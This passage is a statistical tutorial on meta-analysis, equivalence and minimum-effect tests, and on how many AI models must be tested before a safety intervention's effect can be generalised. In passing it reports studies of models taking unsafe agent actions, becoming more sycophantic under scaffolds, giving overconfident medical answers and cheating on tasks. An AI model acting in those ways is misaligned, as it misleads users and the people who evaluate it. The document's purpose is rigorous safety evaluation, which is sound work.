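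Teams with few models often make the same mistake by switching to a common-effect analysis when they find no significant heterogeneity. Higgins and colleagues warn against this because the effects in two to four studies may differ just as much as those in a larger collection, even if the test does not detect the difference. They suggest that teams consider reporting the individual results instead of combining them, and that teams that do combine them use plausible values of tau or a Bayesian analysis.

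A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of tau is before the team looks at its data. The team then updates this distribution with the data. The prediction averages over the updated distribution, so it allows for real differences between models even when the best single estimate of tau is zero. A common choice is a half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero. With a scale of 5 points, it gives a probability of about 68% that tau is below 5 and about 95% that it is below 10.

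| How the calculation treats tau | Prediction interval, version A (points) | Prediction interval, version B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As known and equal to its estimate | 4 to 17 | −3 to 24 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 5 | 1 to 20 | −1 to 22 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 10 | −2 to 23 | −4 to 25 |

The priors remove most of the contradiction between the two versions. Version A still gives slightly narrower intervals because its data are compatible with very small values of tau that version B's data rule out.

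The table also shows that this approach is sensitive to the choice of prior, which determines whether the interval in version A includes zero. This sensitivity can persist with more data. When Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed the 14 studies of people with eating disorders, the lower end of the prediction interval ranged from −0.008 to −0.16 as they changed the prior and the assumed shape of the distribution. A team should therefore choose its prior before seeing the results and also report the results under a wider one. It can base the prior on how much the effects of similar interventions have varied between models, so published estimates of tau are valuable even when they come from small studies.

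### A check on six models

*SameFact* provides real data for this kind of prediction. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent can take a proposed action. The situations in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether the action is safe, such as whether a policy permits an upload. The outcome is safety sensitivity, how much more often a model takes the action when it is safe than when it is unsafe.

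The researchers varied two features of the request. With checkpoint framing, they told the model that its answer was only a decision, that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn. With natural framing, they asked it to continue its work. They also varied whether the model could choose other actions or could only take the proposed action or stop. A developer could use either change in a safety intervention, although neither was designed as one. The table gives the effect of each change on safety sensitivity, followed by averages and intervals calculated from the six results.

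| Model | Effect of checkpoint framing (points) | Effect of restricting the choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 29.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma | 16.4 | −6.3 |
| Qwen | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek | 11.1 | 20.4 |
| Mistral | 10.9 | −4.3 |
| MiniMax | 8.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| 95% interval for the average | 6.9 to 22.8 | −6.6 to 15.3 |
| 95% prediction interval | −6 to 36 | −24 to 33 |

Checkpoint framing raised safety sensitivity in all six models, and each model's 95% interval excludes zero. The data support the claim that it works on average across models of this kind, but not quite the claim that it will work in a new model. The standard deviation of the true effects across models (tau) is about 7.4 points, and the prediction interval for a new model extends down to −6, although the chance of a negative effect is only about 6% if the effects follow a normal distribution.

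Much of that width comes from GLM. Without it, the prediction interval would run from about 4 to 20 points and exclude zero. But nothing suggests that the GLM result is a mistake. A team that had tested only the other five models would have published the narrower interval, and then found an effect of 29 points when it tested GLM.

The interval also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution is symmetric, so one unusually large effect makes unusually small ones seem more likely too. If the team instead assumed that the logarithms of the effects were normal, the prediction interval would run from about 4 to 44 points. Only positive effects have logarithms, so this assumption rules out a reversal whatever the data show, and the interval would not be evidence against one. Six results are far too few to show which shape is right. Making no assumption about shape isn't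 practical either. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees only that at least 95% of true effects are within 4.47 standard deviations of the average. In version B, that range would run from −6 to 27 points even if the average and tau were known exactly.

Restricting the choice clearly raised safety sensitivity in Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM but clearly lowered it in Mistral and Gemma. A common-effect analysis that treated the six results as independent would give an estimated benefit of about 4 points, with an interval from 3 to 5. Only GLM's effect is in that range. The random-effects intervals correctly show that even the direction of the average effect is uncertain.

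The two features also interacted. In five models, restricting the choice raised safety sensitivity 12 to 28 points more (or lowered it that much less) under checkpoint framing than under natural framing. A prediction interval based on those five models would run from about 0 to 36 points. In the sixth model, DeepSeek, the difference was −24 points, well outside that interval.

Both failed predictions are for the model with the most extreme result on that effect, so they exaggerate how often prediction intervals fail. Leaving out each of the six models in turn, for each of the three effects, gives 18 predictions. Only these two miss, and 95% intervals should miss about one. But both missed by a wide margin, which supports the advice in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* to interpret these intervals cautiously even when they achieve their stated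 coverage on average. An interval from one small study may cover far more or far less than 95% of the true effects.

### Are the tested models a sample of anything?

All of these predictions assume that the next model's effect comes from the same distribution as the others. A critic can object that this assumption has no basis. Researchers don't sample AI models at random, and they have no fixed population to sample from, because nobody has listed the "models of this kind" and developers keep releasing new ones. The models are also not independent, because developers borrow each other's methods and data. On this view, tau describes only the spread among the few models that were convenient to test, and a prediction interval doesn't justify a claim about other models.

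Medical researchers face a similar objection, and Higgins and colleagues accept much of it. They write that the infinite population assumed in the classical interpretation does not exist, and that it is a mistake to think of studies as randomly sampled, because scientists design each trial in response to earlier ones.

They reply that a random-effects analysis can rest on a judgment called exchangeability instead of on random sampling. Effects are exchangeable if they may differ but nothing known beforehand indicates which will be larger. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the effects stays the same however their labels are rearranged. Under broad conditions, exchangeability implies that the effects behave like independent draws from a common distribution, even though nobody sampled them at random.

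In the four-model example, the developer has to ask whether anything known in advance suggests that the effect in the fifth model will be larger or smaller than in the other four. If not, the prediction is reasonable. Exchangeability allows a weak prediction even without assuming a normal distribution. The fifth model is as likely as any other to have the smallest effect of the five, so there is a one in five chance that its effect will be smaller than in all four tested models. The developer can't tell from this how much smaller it might be.

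The reply meets the objection about random sampling, but the developer must still judge whether the models are exchangeable, and that judgment can be wrong. Models are easiest to regard as exchangeable when one knows little about them, but knowing little doesn't justify confidence. Learning more often reveals differences that make them no longer exchangeable. For example, base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 responded differently to consistency training, so anyone who knows this should not treat the two types as exchangeable for that method. Two Qwen models are also likely to respond more similarly than a Qwen model and a Llama model.

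Researchers can handle some of these differences by assuming partial exchangeability, which treats models as exchangeable only after accounting for their known properties. SameFact may contain an example. GLM and Gemma had the lowest safety sensitivity under natural framing, about 2 and 10 points, and gained the most from checkpoint framing. If that pattern is real, a developer who first measured a new model's sensitivity under natural framing could make a better prediction than the interval from −6 to 36. But the pattern rests on six models and became visible only after the results were in, so it needs testing on new models.

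A developer may also reject exchangeability, for instance because none of the tested models shares the new model's architecture. The random-effects average and the prediction interval then no longer apply to the new model. The results for the tested models remain valid, including each model's effect, their average and any evidence that the effect changed direction. They can still refute a claim that the intervention helps every model, but they provide no statistical basis for estimating its effect in the new one. For that, the developer needs either a well-supported explanation of why the intervention works that also applies to the new architecture, or a direct test. A test with 310 prompts per arm would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 4 points, roughly the same precision as the prediction from version B, without assuming that the new model resembles the others.

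## Testing for equivalence and for a minimum effect

An equivalence test, unlike overlapping confidence intervals, can show that an intervention works about equally well in two models. Researchers start by assuming that the effects differ by an important amount, and they conclude that the effects are similar only if the data rule that out.

The standard method, the two one-sided tests procedure, comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs about as much of it as of the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares it with an older method, which accepted two drugs as equivalent if their difference was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an important difference. In Schuirmann's example, a difference of 20 units would matter and a small study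 observes a difference of 10. Under the older method, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, so a more precise estimate turns a pass into a failure. Under the two one-sided tests procedure, the precise study passes and the noisy one fails, which is the sensible result.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before seeing the results, fix the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
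2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference at or below minus the margin ("too low").
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference at or above the margin ("too high").
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

If d is the observed difference, s its standard error and m the margin, both of these must hold:

(d + m)/s > 1.645 and (m − d)/s > 1.645.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of d, lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on one side. The true difference can't be both too low and too high, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

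With a margin of 5 points, three comparisons from the four-model example come out as follows.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Model 2 (6) and Model 3 (15) | 9 | −0.3 to 18.3 | Undecided |
| Version B, Model 2 (6) and Model 3 (15) | 9 | 6.7 to 11.3 | Differ by more than the margin |
| Version B, Model 4 (9) and Model 1 (12) | 3 | 0.7 to 5.3 | Undecided |

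In version A, the effects could be equal or 18 points apart. In version B, the whole interval for the same pair lies above 5 points, so the team has shown a difference that matters.

The last comparison narrowly fails to show equivalence. The data easily rule out a difference of −5 points, but the test against +5 gives p = 0.08. The difference is also statistically significant (p = 0.03). That would not have prevented a finding of equivalence, because an effect can be both statistically different from zero and small enough to ignore, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists. If the estimate stayed at 3 points, the team would need about 6,800 prompts per arm instead of 5,000 to show equivalence.

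### What an equivalence test costs

Lakens calculates that comparing two averages with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,713 observations per group for 80% power. When rates are near 50%, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. Comparing an intervention's effects on two models involves four rates instead of two, which doubles the observations needed per group. A team therefore needs about 3,400 prompts per arm in each model, or nearly 14,000 responses in total, if the arms and models use separate prompts.

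Even that assumes the true difference is exactly zero. If the true difference is 2 points, the team needs about 6,900 prompts per arm to show that the effects differ by less than 5, and if it is 4 points, the team needs about 62,000. With fewer than about 1,080 prompts per arm, the 90% interval is too wide to fit inside the margin whatever the observed difference, so Version A, with 310, could not have shown equivalence.

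If the team uses the same prompts throughout and the sampling errors of the two effects have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement halves to about 1,700 prompts. The saving can be much larger when the two sets of answers are nearly identical. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports 1,707 comparisons between original models and versions compressed to run more cheaply. When two models have the same accuracy, the variance of the paired difference depends only on how often one is right and the other wrong. In the typical comparison, this was about 12% of questions, and pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 4.2. The factor ranged from 2.3 to 14.7 across benchmarks. Singh's tables of required questions give each one-sided test 80% power, which leaves only about a 60% chance of passing both. A team using the tables should therefore plan for nearly 40%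 more questions.

A safety intervention is supposed to change a model's behavior, so pairing results from the same cases with and without it reduces the number of cases needed by less than if the results rarely changed. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models the same medical cases with and without a safety prompt. The prompt changed the safety verdict in 400 of 1,200 pairs. Those counts imply that pairing would have reduced the number of cases needed by a factor of only about 1.6.

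To use pairing, a team has to record which result belongs to which prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for individual test items but did not link them across conditions, so it had to test equivalence on averages from three runs. It described the results only as consistent with equivalence.

### Choosing the margin

The margin defines what counts as "the same," and it can't be determined statistically. Schuirmann wrote that it should be set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" For a safety intervention, the margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. If a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a 5-percentage-point difference means 5,000 more unsafe responses a month, and the developer can judge whether that would change its choice of safeguards. The baseline also matters, because if a model acts unsafely on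 4% of prompts, a 5-point margin is larger than its entire rate of unsafe behavior.

When psychologists have no theory or cost-benefit analysis to guide them, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect their study has enough power to examine. This makes the limits of a small study obvious, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim. With 310 prompts per arm, the margin would be almost 17 points, and a team could call effects of 6 and 20 points equivalent if it measured them precisely enough.

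*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale and also reported results at 5 and 7 points. It justified the 3-point margin on the grounds that 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. But disagreement over single translations doesn't make an average difference unimportant, because the disagreements can largely cancel out over thousands of cases while the difference remains. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) recorded a margin of 10 points in its internal protocol but acknowledged that its archived materials contain no rationale based on power or the costs of deployment. Fixing a margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit their results, but readers still need a reason to accept it.

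A finding of equivalence is weak evidence if the margin was chosen after the results were known, because any two effects are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. In version B, Models 1 and 4 fail the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points and pass with a margin of 6. A team that saw the interval end at 5.3 could pick 6 and report equivalence. The 5% limit on false claims would no longer hold, because a team that always sets the margin just outside the interval will always pass.

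Published results can be just as sensitive to the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The paper reported both results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin. However, when Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none stated a numerical margin in advance.

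A team without a defensible margin can instead report the tightest one its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did. That margin was 5.3 points for Models 1 and 4 in version B, and 18.3 points for Models 2 and 3 in version A. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, similarly report "exclusion bounds", the effects that their data rule out. Such a bound is valid even though it comes from the data, because reporting it does not imply that differences within it are harmless. Readers can compare it with a margin of their own.

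### More than two models

To claim that an intervention has equivalent effects in several models, a team can require every pair of models to pass the equivalence test. Version B fails because the instruction's effects in Models 2 and 3 clearly differ by more than 5 points. The requirement is hard to meet even when all the true effects are equal. With 3,400 separate prompts per arm, each pair has an 80% chance of passing, but all six pairs of four models would pass only about 43% of the time.

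*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) applied the all-pairs approach to models' scores rather than to the effects of an intervention. In the study, 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers matched expert references. Eight models had similar scores. All 28 pairs among them were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 were equivalent within 3 points. For the largest gaps, only a paired analysis could support even the 5-point margin. If the test treated Llama's and ChatGPT's scores as independent, the published intervals imply that the 90% interval for their difference extends to about 6.6 points, which is outside that margin.

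Another approach is to set a limit on tau, the between-model standard deviation, and require the upper bound of its confidence interval to fall below that limit. This requires more evidence than all-pairs testing because a bound on tau describes a wider population of similar models, not just the models tested. In version B, the one-sided 95% upper bound on tau is 11.3 points, which is larger than the average effect, so the team could not call these effects equivalent under any reasonable limit.

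### Pooled equivalence can hide opposite effects

A large study can precisely establish equivalence on average even when individual models behave quite differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools or calls it several times to complete a task. The study compared direct prompting with three scaffolds, using six models from different developers, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

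Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. Their 90% intervals, −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, were both within the margin, so both scaffolds passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points and clearly failed.

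The results for individual models are less reassuring.

| Model | ReAct (points) | Multi-agent (points) | Map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Under the "equivalent" multi-agent scaffold, three of the six models changed by almost 4 points, about twice the margin, one in the opposite direction to the other two. These changes are probably not just noise. Across the study's 46,354 paired comparisons, 14.8% of answers changed between safe and unsafe. At that rate, each model's estimate would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and all three changes would lie outside the margin even after allowing for sampling error.

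Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on a test of social bias by 7.6 points and raised scores on a test of truthfulness by 4.1. Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, only four were equivalent to direct prompting.

The models differed most in how map-reduce affected their scores on a test of sycophancy. The score fell by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 in Llama 4, a gap of 35.6 points on the same questions. The pooled change was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.54 to +2.07. If the upper end had been 0.08 points lower, the study would have had to report that map-reduce was equivalent to direct prompting on this benchmark, even though it made one model much more sycophantic and another much less.

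These figures describe measured safety, which may differ from how safely the models act in practice. Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the model worked on the parts of each question. On a subset of the bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models but none in Llama 4. The changes largely cancel out in the pooled test, whatever their cause.

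The pooled intervals also apply only to these six models, because Gringras resampled the questions but not the models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) accounted for variation between models when it compared two ways of extracting information from activations in ten models. It calculated one difference per model and took the standard error from the spread of those differences. Applying this method to the six changes in the table gives 90% intervals of about −2.4 to 0.9 points for ReAct and −3.2 to 1.6 for the multi-agent scaffold, both of which extend beyond the 2-point margin. Gringras's study therefore doesn't establish equivalence on average across models of this kind, let alone in each of them.

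### Safety claims usually need a minimum effect

A developer rarely needs an intervention to have equal effects across models, because gains of 6 and 15 points are both worth having. Equal effects also aren't enough to justify using it. Effects of 0 and 1 point are equivalent within a 5-point margin, but neither is a reason to adopt the intervention. Equivalence matters mainly when a developer wants to use the result from one model as an estimate for another.

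For most safety claims, it is enough to show that the effect exceeds a useful minimum in every model. The test resembles half of an equivalence test. The team chooses the minimum in advance, then checks whether each model's one-sided 95% lower bound (1.645 standard errors below the estimate) exceeds that minimum. The table applies this test to the four-model example with a minimum of 3 points.

| Model | Effect (points) | Lower bound, version A | Lower bound, version B |
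|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Model 2 | 6 | −0.6 | 4.4 |
| Model 3 | 15 | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Model 4 | 9 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

In version B, all four models pass the minimum-effect test, so the team can claim that the instruction improves safety by more than 3 points in each of them. This result matters more to the instruction's users than the test of equal effects, which version B fails. In version A, Models 2 and 4 fail the minimum-effect test. Their effects may well exceed 3 points, but the data don't show it.

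The minimum-effect test can also require far fewer prompts. If the true effect in a model is 9 points, about 860 prompts per arm give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 3 points. The number required rises as the true effect approaches the minimum, and for an effect of 6 points it is about 3,400 per arm.

Afrasyab's medical study illustrates this with real models. The safety prompt told each model to list the available and missing evidence and to avoid giving a definite diagnosis or treatment when the evidence was insufficient. An AI judge decided whether each answer was unsafely overconfident.

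| Model | Unsafe without prompt (%) | Unsafe with prompt (%) | Effect (points) | 95% interval (points) | Share of unsafe answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 | 15.3 | 43.0 | 37.0 to 49.0 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 | 50.7 | 30.0 | 24.0 to 36.3 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 27.0 | 19.3 | 13.3 to 25.3 | 42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 2.0 to 10.7 | 53% |

The prompt helped all four models, but by very different amounts. The one-sided lower bound for Grok is about 2.7 points, so the results support a minimum effect of 2 points in every model, but not a minimum of 3 points. Grok has the smallest effect in points mainly because it had few unsafe answers to remove. Gemini has the smallest effect when measured by the share of unsafe answers removed. The team's choice of unit therefore determines which model is most likely to fail the test.

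The minimum effect that a study can claim also depends on the judge. When Afrasyab used a second AI judge, the average reduction fell from 24.7 points to 13.1. The prompt helped according to both judges, but a claim of "at least 15 points on average" would hold only with the first.

A model can show the minimum effect and still be unsafe. Gemini improved by 30 points but still gave unsafe answers half the time, so a developer may also need to set a maximum rate of unsafe answers. A minimum effect also doesn't account for the intervention's side effects. On cases with complete information, the prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and 58 points for Gemini.

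A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a performance loss larger than a stated margin. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which presents a method for AI agents that must follow policies, used this test on six sets of runs with a margin of 0.10 in task reward. Four sets failed only because 15 tasks gave confidence intervals that were too wide, and the paper correctly attributes these failures to too little data rather than harm. A team that wants to claim that an intervention is useful and doesn't reduce performance too much should plan to collect enough data to pass both a minimum-effect test and a non-inferiority test in every model.

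### Why every model can use the 5% level

Testing many models usually increases the risk of a false positive. Suppose an instruction's true effect is exactly 3 points in each of four models, and a team tests independently, at the 5% level, whether each effect exceeds 3. The team has about a 19% chance of making at least one false claim. Researchers who make a separate claim about each model therefore need to correct for the number of tests. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) ran equivalence tests under four conditions in each study and used the Holm method, which demands stronger evidence when there are more tests.

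No correction is necessary when the team makes a single claim that requires every test to pass. Suppose that the instruction works well in three models but improves the fourth by only 3 points. The claim that it exceeds 3 points in all four is then false, and the team can make it only if the fourth model passes by chance. That happens at most 5% of the time. The other three tests can only make the false claim less likely, because they give the team more ways to fail. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general argument in one line. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one:

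P(A and B) ≤ P(A) ≤ 5%.

For the same reason, the two halves of an equivalence test can each use the 5% level, and so can all the pairs in a comparison of several models. This works only if the team fixes the list of models in advance, because a team that can drop a failing model and make the claim about the rest no longer requires every test to pass.

Requiring every model to pass raises the risk of missing a true result. If each of four models has an 80% chance of passing and the models are tested on separate prompts, all four pass only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 95% power in each test, which takes about 70% more prompts. With 20 models and 80% power for each, all would pass only about 1% of the time, even if the intervention worked well in every one.

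## How many models are enough

Testing more models makes it harder to show that an intervention works in all of them, but it strengthens any claim about untested models. How many models a team needs depends on the claim. Six can be enough to detect an average effect, but showing that at least 95% of models benefit takes 59, even if the intervention works in all of them.

These calculations assume that the models are exchangeable and independent. Related models carry less information, so the real requirements are usually higher.

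### The average effect

Extra prompts reduce sampling error but do nothing about the differences between models. If a team tests k models and each effect has standard error s, the standard error of the average is

√((τ² + s²)/k).

Unlimited prompts would reduce s to zero, but the standard error of the average still couldn't fall below τ/√k. If τ is 4 points and the team has four models, that minimum is 2 points.

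This limits the study's power, the chance that it detects a real effect. Suppose that rates are near 50%, as before, that the intervention improves safety by 6 points on average, and that tau is 4 points. The table gives the chance of a significant result at the 5% level when the team treats each model's effect as one observation.

| Models | 310 prompts per arm | 5,000 prompts per arm | Unlimited prompts |
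|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| 4 | 32% | 51% | 53% |
| 8 | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 85% | 98% | 99% |

With four models, no number of prompts can raise the power above 53%. Eight models with 310 prompts per arm give much higher power than four with 5,000, and need only an eighth as many responses.

Psychologists face the same ceiling when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that if the number of stimuli is fixed, adding people raises power only up to a maximum set by the stimuli. Conventional power calculations miss this because they do not treat stimuli as a source of random variation. A team makes the same mistake if it calculates how many prompts it needs in one model and assumes this number will also support a claim about models in general.

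The number of models needed depends on the size of the average effect relative to tau, the standard deviation of effects across models. With ample prompts, a team needs six models for 80% power if the average effect is 1.5 times tau, ten if the two are equal, and 34 if the average is half of tau. When the average is half of tau, the intervention would make about 31% of models less safe if the effects follow a normal distribution, so even strong evidence for the average effect would give a developer little assurance that the intervention would make a particular model safer.

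### The next model

An exchangeable fifth model has a one in five chance of doing worse than all four tested ones, because each of the five is equally likely to have the smallest effect. After k tested models, the chance that the next one does worse than all of them is

1/(k + 1).

This is 25% after three models and 5% after 19. The rule also holds for estimated effects, as long as the same test is used for every model.

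A developer who plans to use the intervention in several new models faces a higher risk. With m new models, the chance that at least one of them does worse than all k tested models is m/(k + m). If 19 models have been tested, the chance is 21% for the next five models and 50% for the next 19.

An intervention can have a worse effect on a new model than on any tested model without harming it. In version B of the four-model example, the smallest gain was 6 points, so a fifth model could gain less than that and still benefit.

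The figure of 1/(k + 1) is also an average over all the sets of models a team might have drawn. The 2022 paper *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* describes a stronger guarantee, called a tolerance region, which it traces to the statistician Samuel Wilks. A tolerance region covers at least a stated share of the population, with a stated confidence. When a team tests 19 models, an average of 5% of all models have a smaller effect than the worst one tested, but in one of every 20 such sets, the share is about 15% or more.

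### Most models

A team may want to claim that most models benefit. If a share p of all models benefit, the chance that k randomly drawn models all do is pᵏ. The 95% lower bound on the share is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k)

After three successes in three models, the lower bound on the share of models that benefit is 37%. If only 37% of models benefited, a team would still see three successes 5% of the time. Three successes therefore don't show that the intervention helps at least half of all models, which would take five successes in five models.

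| Models tested | Chance that the next model does worse than all of them | Lower bound on share that benefit, if all succeed | Lower bound if all but one succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 9% | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 5% | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 2% | 95% | 92% |

Brain researchers used this reasoning to defend studies with few subjects. *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?* (Friston, Holmes and Worsley, 1999) distinguished claims about what is typical of a population from claims about its average, and argued that the first kind needs relatively few subjects. A companion paper, *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (Friston, Holmes and colleagues, 1999), noted that if every subject shows an effect, researchers can infer that at least a certain proportion of the population would show it. A note by the Oxford imaging group FMRIB uses a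 proportion of 80% as its example, which requires 14 subjects by the formula above.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation to set safety limits. They run a computer simulation of a reactor many times with randomly drawn inputs and take the highest result as the limit. Wilks worked out in 1941 how many runs this takes. For 95% confidence, *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) gives 29 runs to cover 90% of possible results, 59 to cover 95%, and 299 to cover 99%. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, the method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits well into existing regulation.

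Wilks's method can also support a claim about the size of an effect. If a team tests 59 models and sampling error is negligible, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of models have a larger effect than the smallest one it observed. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that the share of models above the smallest effect follows a beta distribution, whatever the distribution of the effects. The method gives a cautious limit, so the smallest of 59 effects will tend to understate the benefit that 95% of models receive. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), 59 runs gave a limit of 2.31 when the correct value was 1.645.

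### What counts as a success

The lower bounds in the table assume that the team knows which models benefit. In practice, it has a test that sometimes gives a false positive. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, allow for this in psychology experiments. They estimate prevalence, the share of the population that would give a true positive result in the experiment. If the prevalence is γ and the test has a false-positive rate of α, the share θ that will test positive is

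θ = γ + (1 − γ)α.

A team can convert a lower bound on θ into a lower bound on γ by calculating (θ − α)/(1 − α). If all four models tested show a significant benefit at the 5% level, the lower bound is 47% for θ and 45% for γ.

The correction matters much more when a "success" is just an observed change in the right direction, because a useless intervention produces such a change half the time. The strict anti-cheating prompt of Kouremetis and colleagues reduced average cheating for all seven developers. If the developers are treated as independent units, the simple lower bound on the share of developers for which the prompt works is 65%. Correcting for an α of 50% lowers that bound to 30%.

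Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, write that the method applies directly to neural networks. Their Bayesian version gives the same 25% lower bound on prevalence whether an effect appears in 4 of 5 participants, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50. A small study with consistent results can therefore support as strong a claim about prevalence as a large study with mixed results.

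When testing each model, a safety team should count only benefits as successes. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, 32 of 50 participants showed a significant effect, but the positive and negative effects roughly balanced, and the average effect in the population was zero. A team that counted every significant effect in such data as a success would include models that became less safe.

This can happen with real models. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" answers sways a model's next judgment. The effect was significant in ten or eleven of the 12 models, depending on how Temkit removed duplicate records. Ten moved toward their earlier answers, but the eleventh, Qwen3 30B, moved away from its own.

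### At least some of the models tested

A team can also ask how many of the models it tested really benefit from the intervention. The answer doesn't extend to other models, but it is useful when some results are clear and others are not.

Brain researchers had trouble testing the strongest version of this claim, that every subject shows the effect. In 1999, Friston and colleagues introduced a test that compared the weakest result among the subjects with what would be expected if no subject had the effect. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, objected that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose an intervention gives a one-sided p-value of 0.40 in each of four models. If it had no effect in any of them, all four p-values would be that low only 0.40⁴, or 2.6%, of the time. The combined result is significant, but it shows only that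 the intervention works in at least one model. To show that it works in all four, the team needs a p-value below 0.05 in each.

In reply, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, recast the question as whether at least a given number of effects are real. Benjamini and Heller (2008) published a general test for this, called a partial-conjunction test. *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes how a team can test for at least u real effects by ignoring the u − 1 smallest p-values and combining the rest. If only u − 1 models benefit, they could produce all the ignored p-values, so the evidence that at least u benefit has to come from the others.

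The simplest version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by (k − u + 1). In version A of the example, with 310 prompts per arm, it gives these results:

| Claim | One-sided p-value used | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 models benefits | 0.00009 | 4 | 0.0004 |
| At least 2 benefit | 0.0013 | 3 | 0.004 |
| At least 3 benefit | 0.012 | 2 | 0.024 |
| All 4 benefit | 0.067 | 1 | 0.067 |

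The team can claim that the instruction helps at least three of the four models. Trying several values of u requires no further correction, as long as the team starts at u = 1 and stops at the first test that fails. The instruction might not help the fourth model and could even make it worse. The evidence also supports only a much weaker claim about the wider population of models, because three successes in four give a lower bound of 25% on the share that benefit.

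*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommended partial-conjunction tests for comparing two algorithms on many datasets. Researchers in the field usually just counted the datasets with significant results, which can overstate how often one algorithm is better. With 100 datasets and no real differences, counting produces five false positives on average and has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one.

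Dror and colleagues advise using the simple version of the test when results may depend on each other. A version based on Fisher's method is often more powerful but requires independent results. Models tested on the same prompts have related sampling errors, so the simple version is safer for them.

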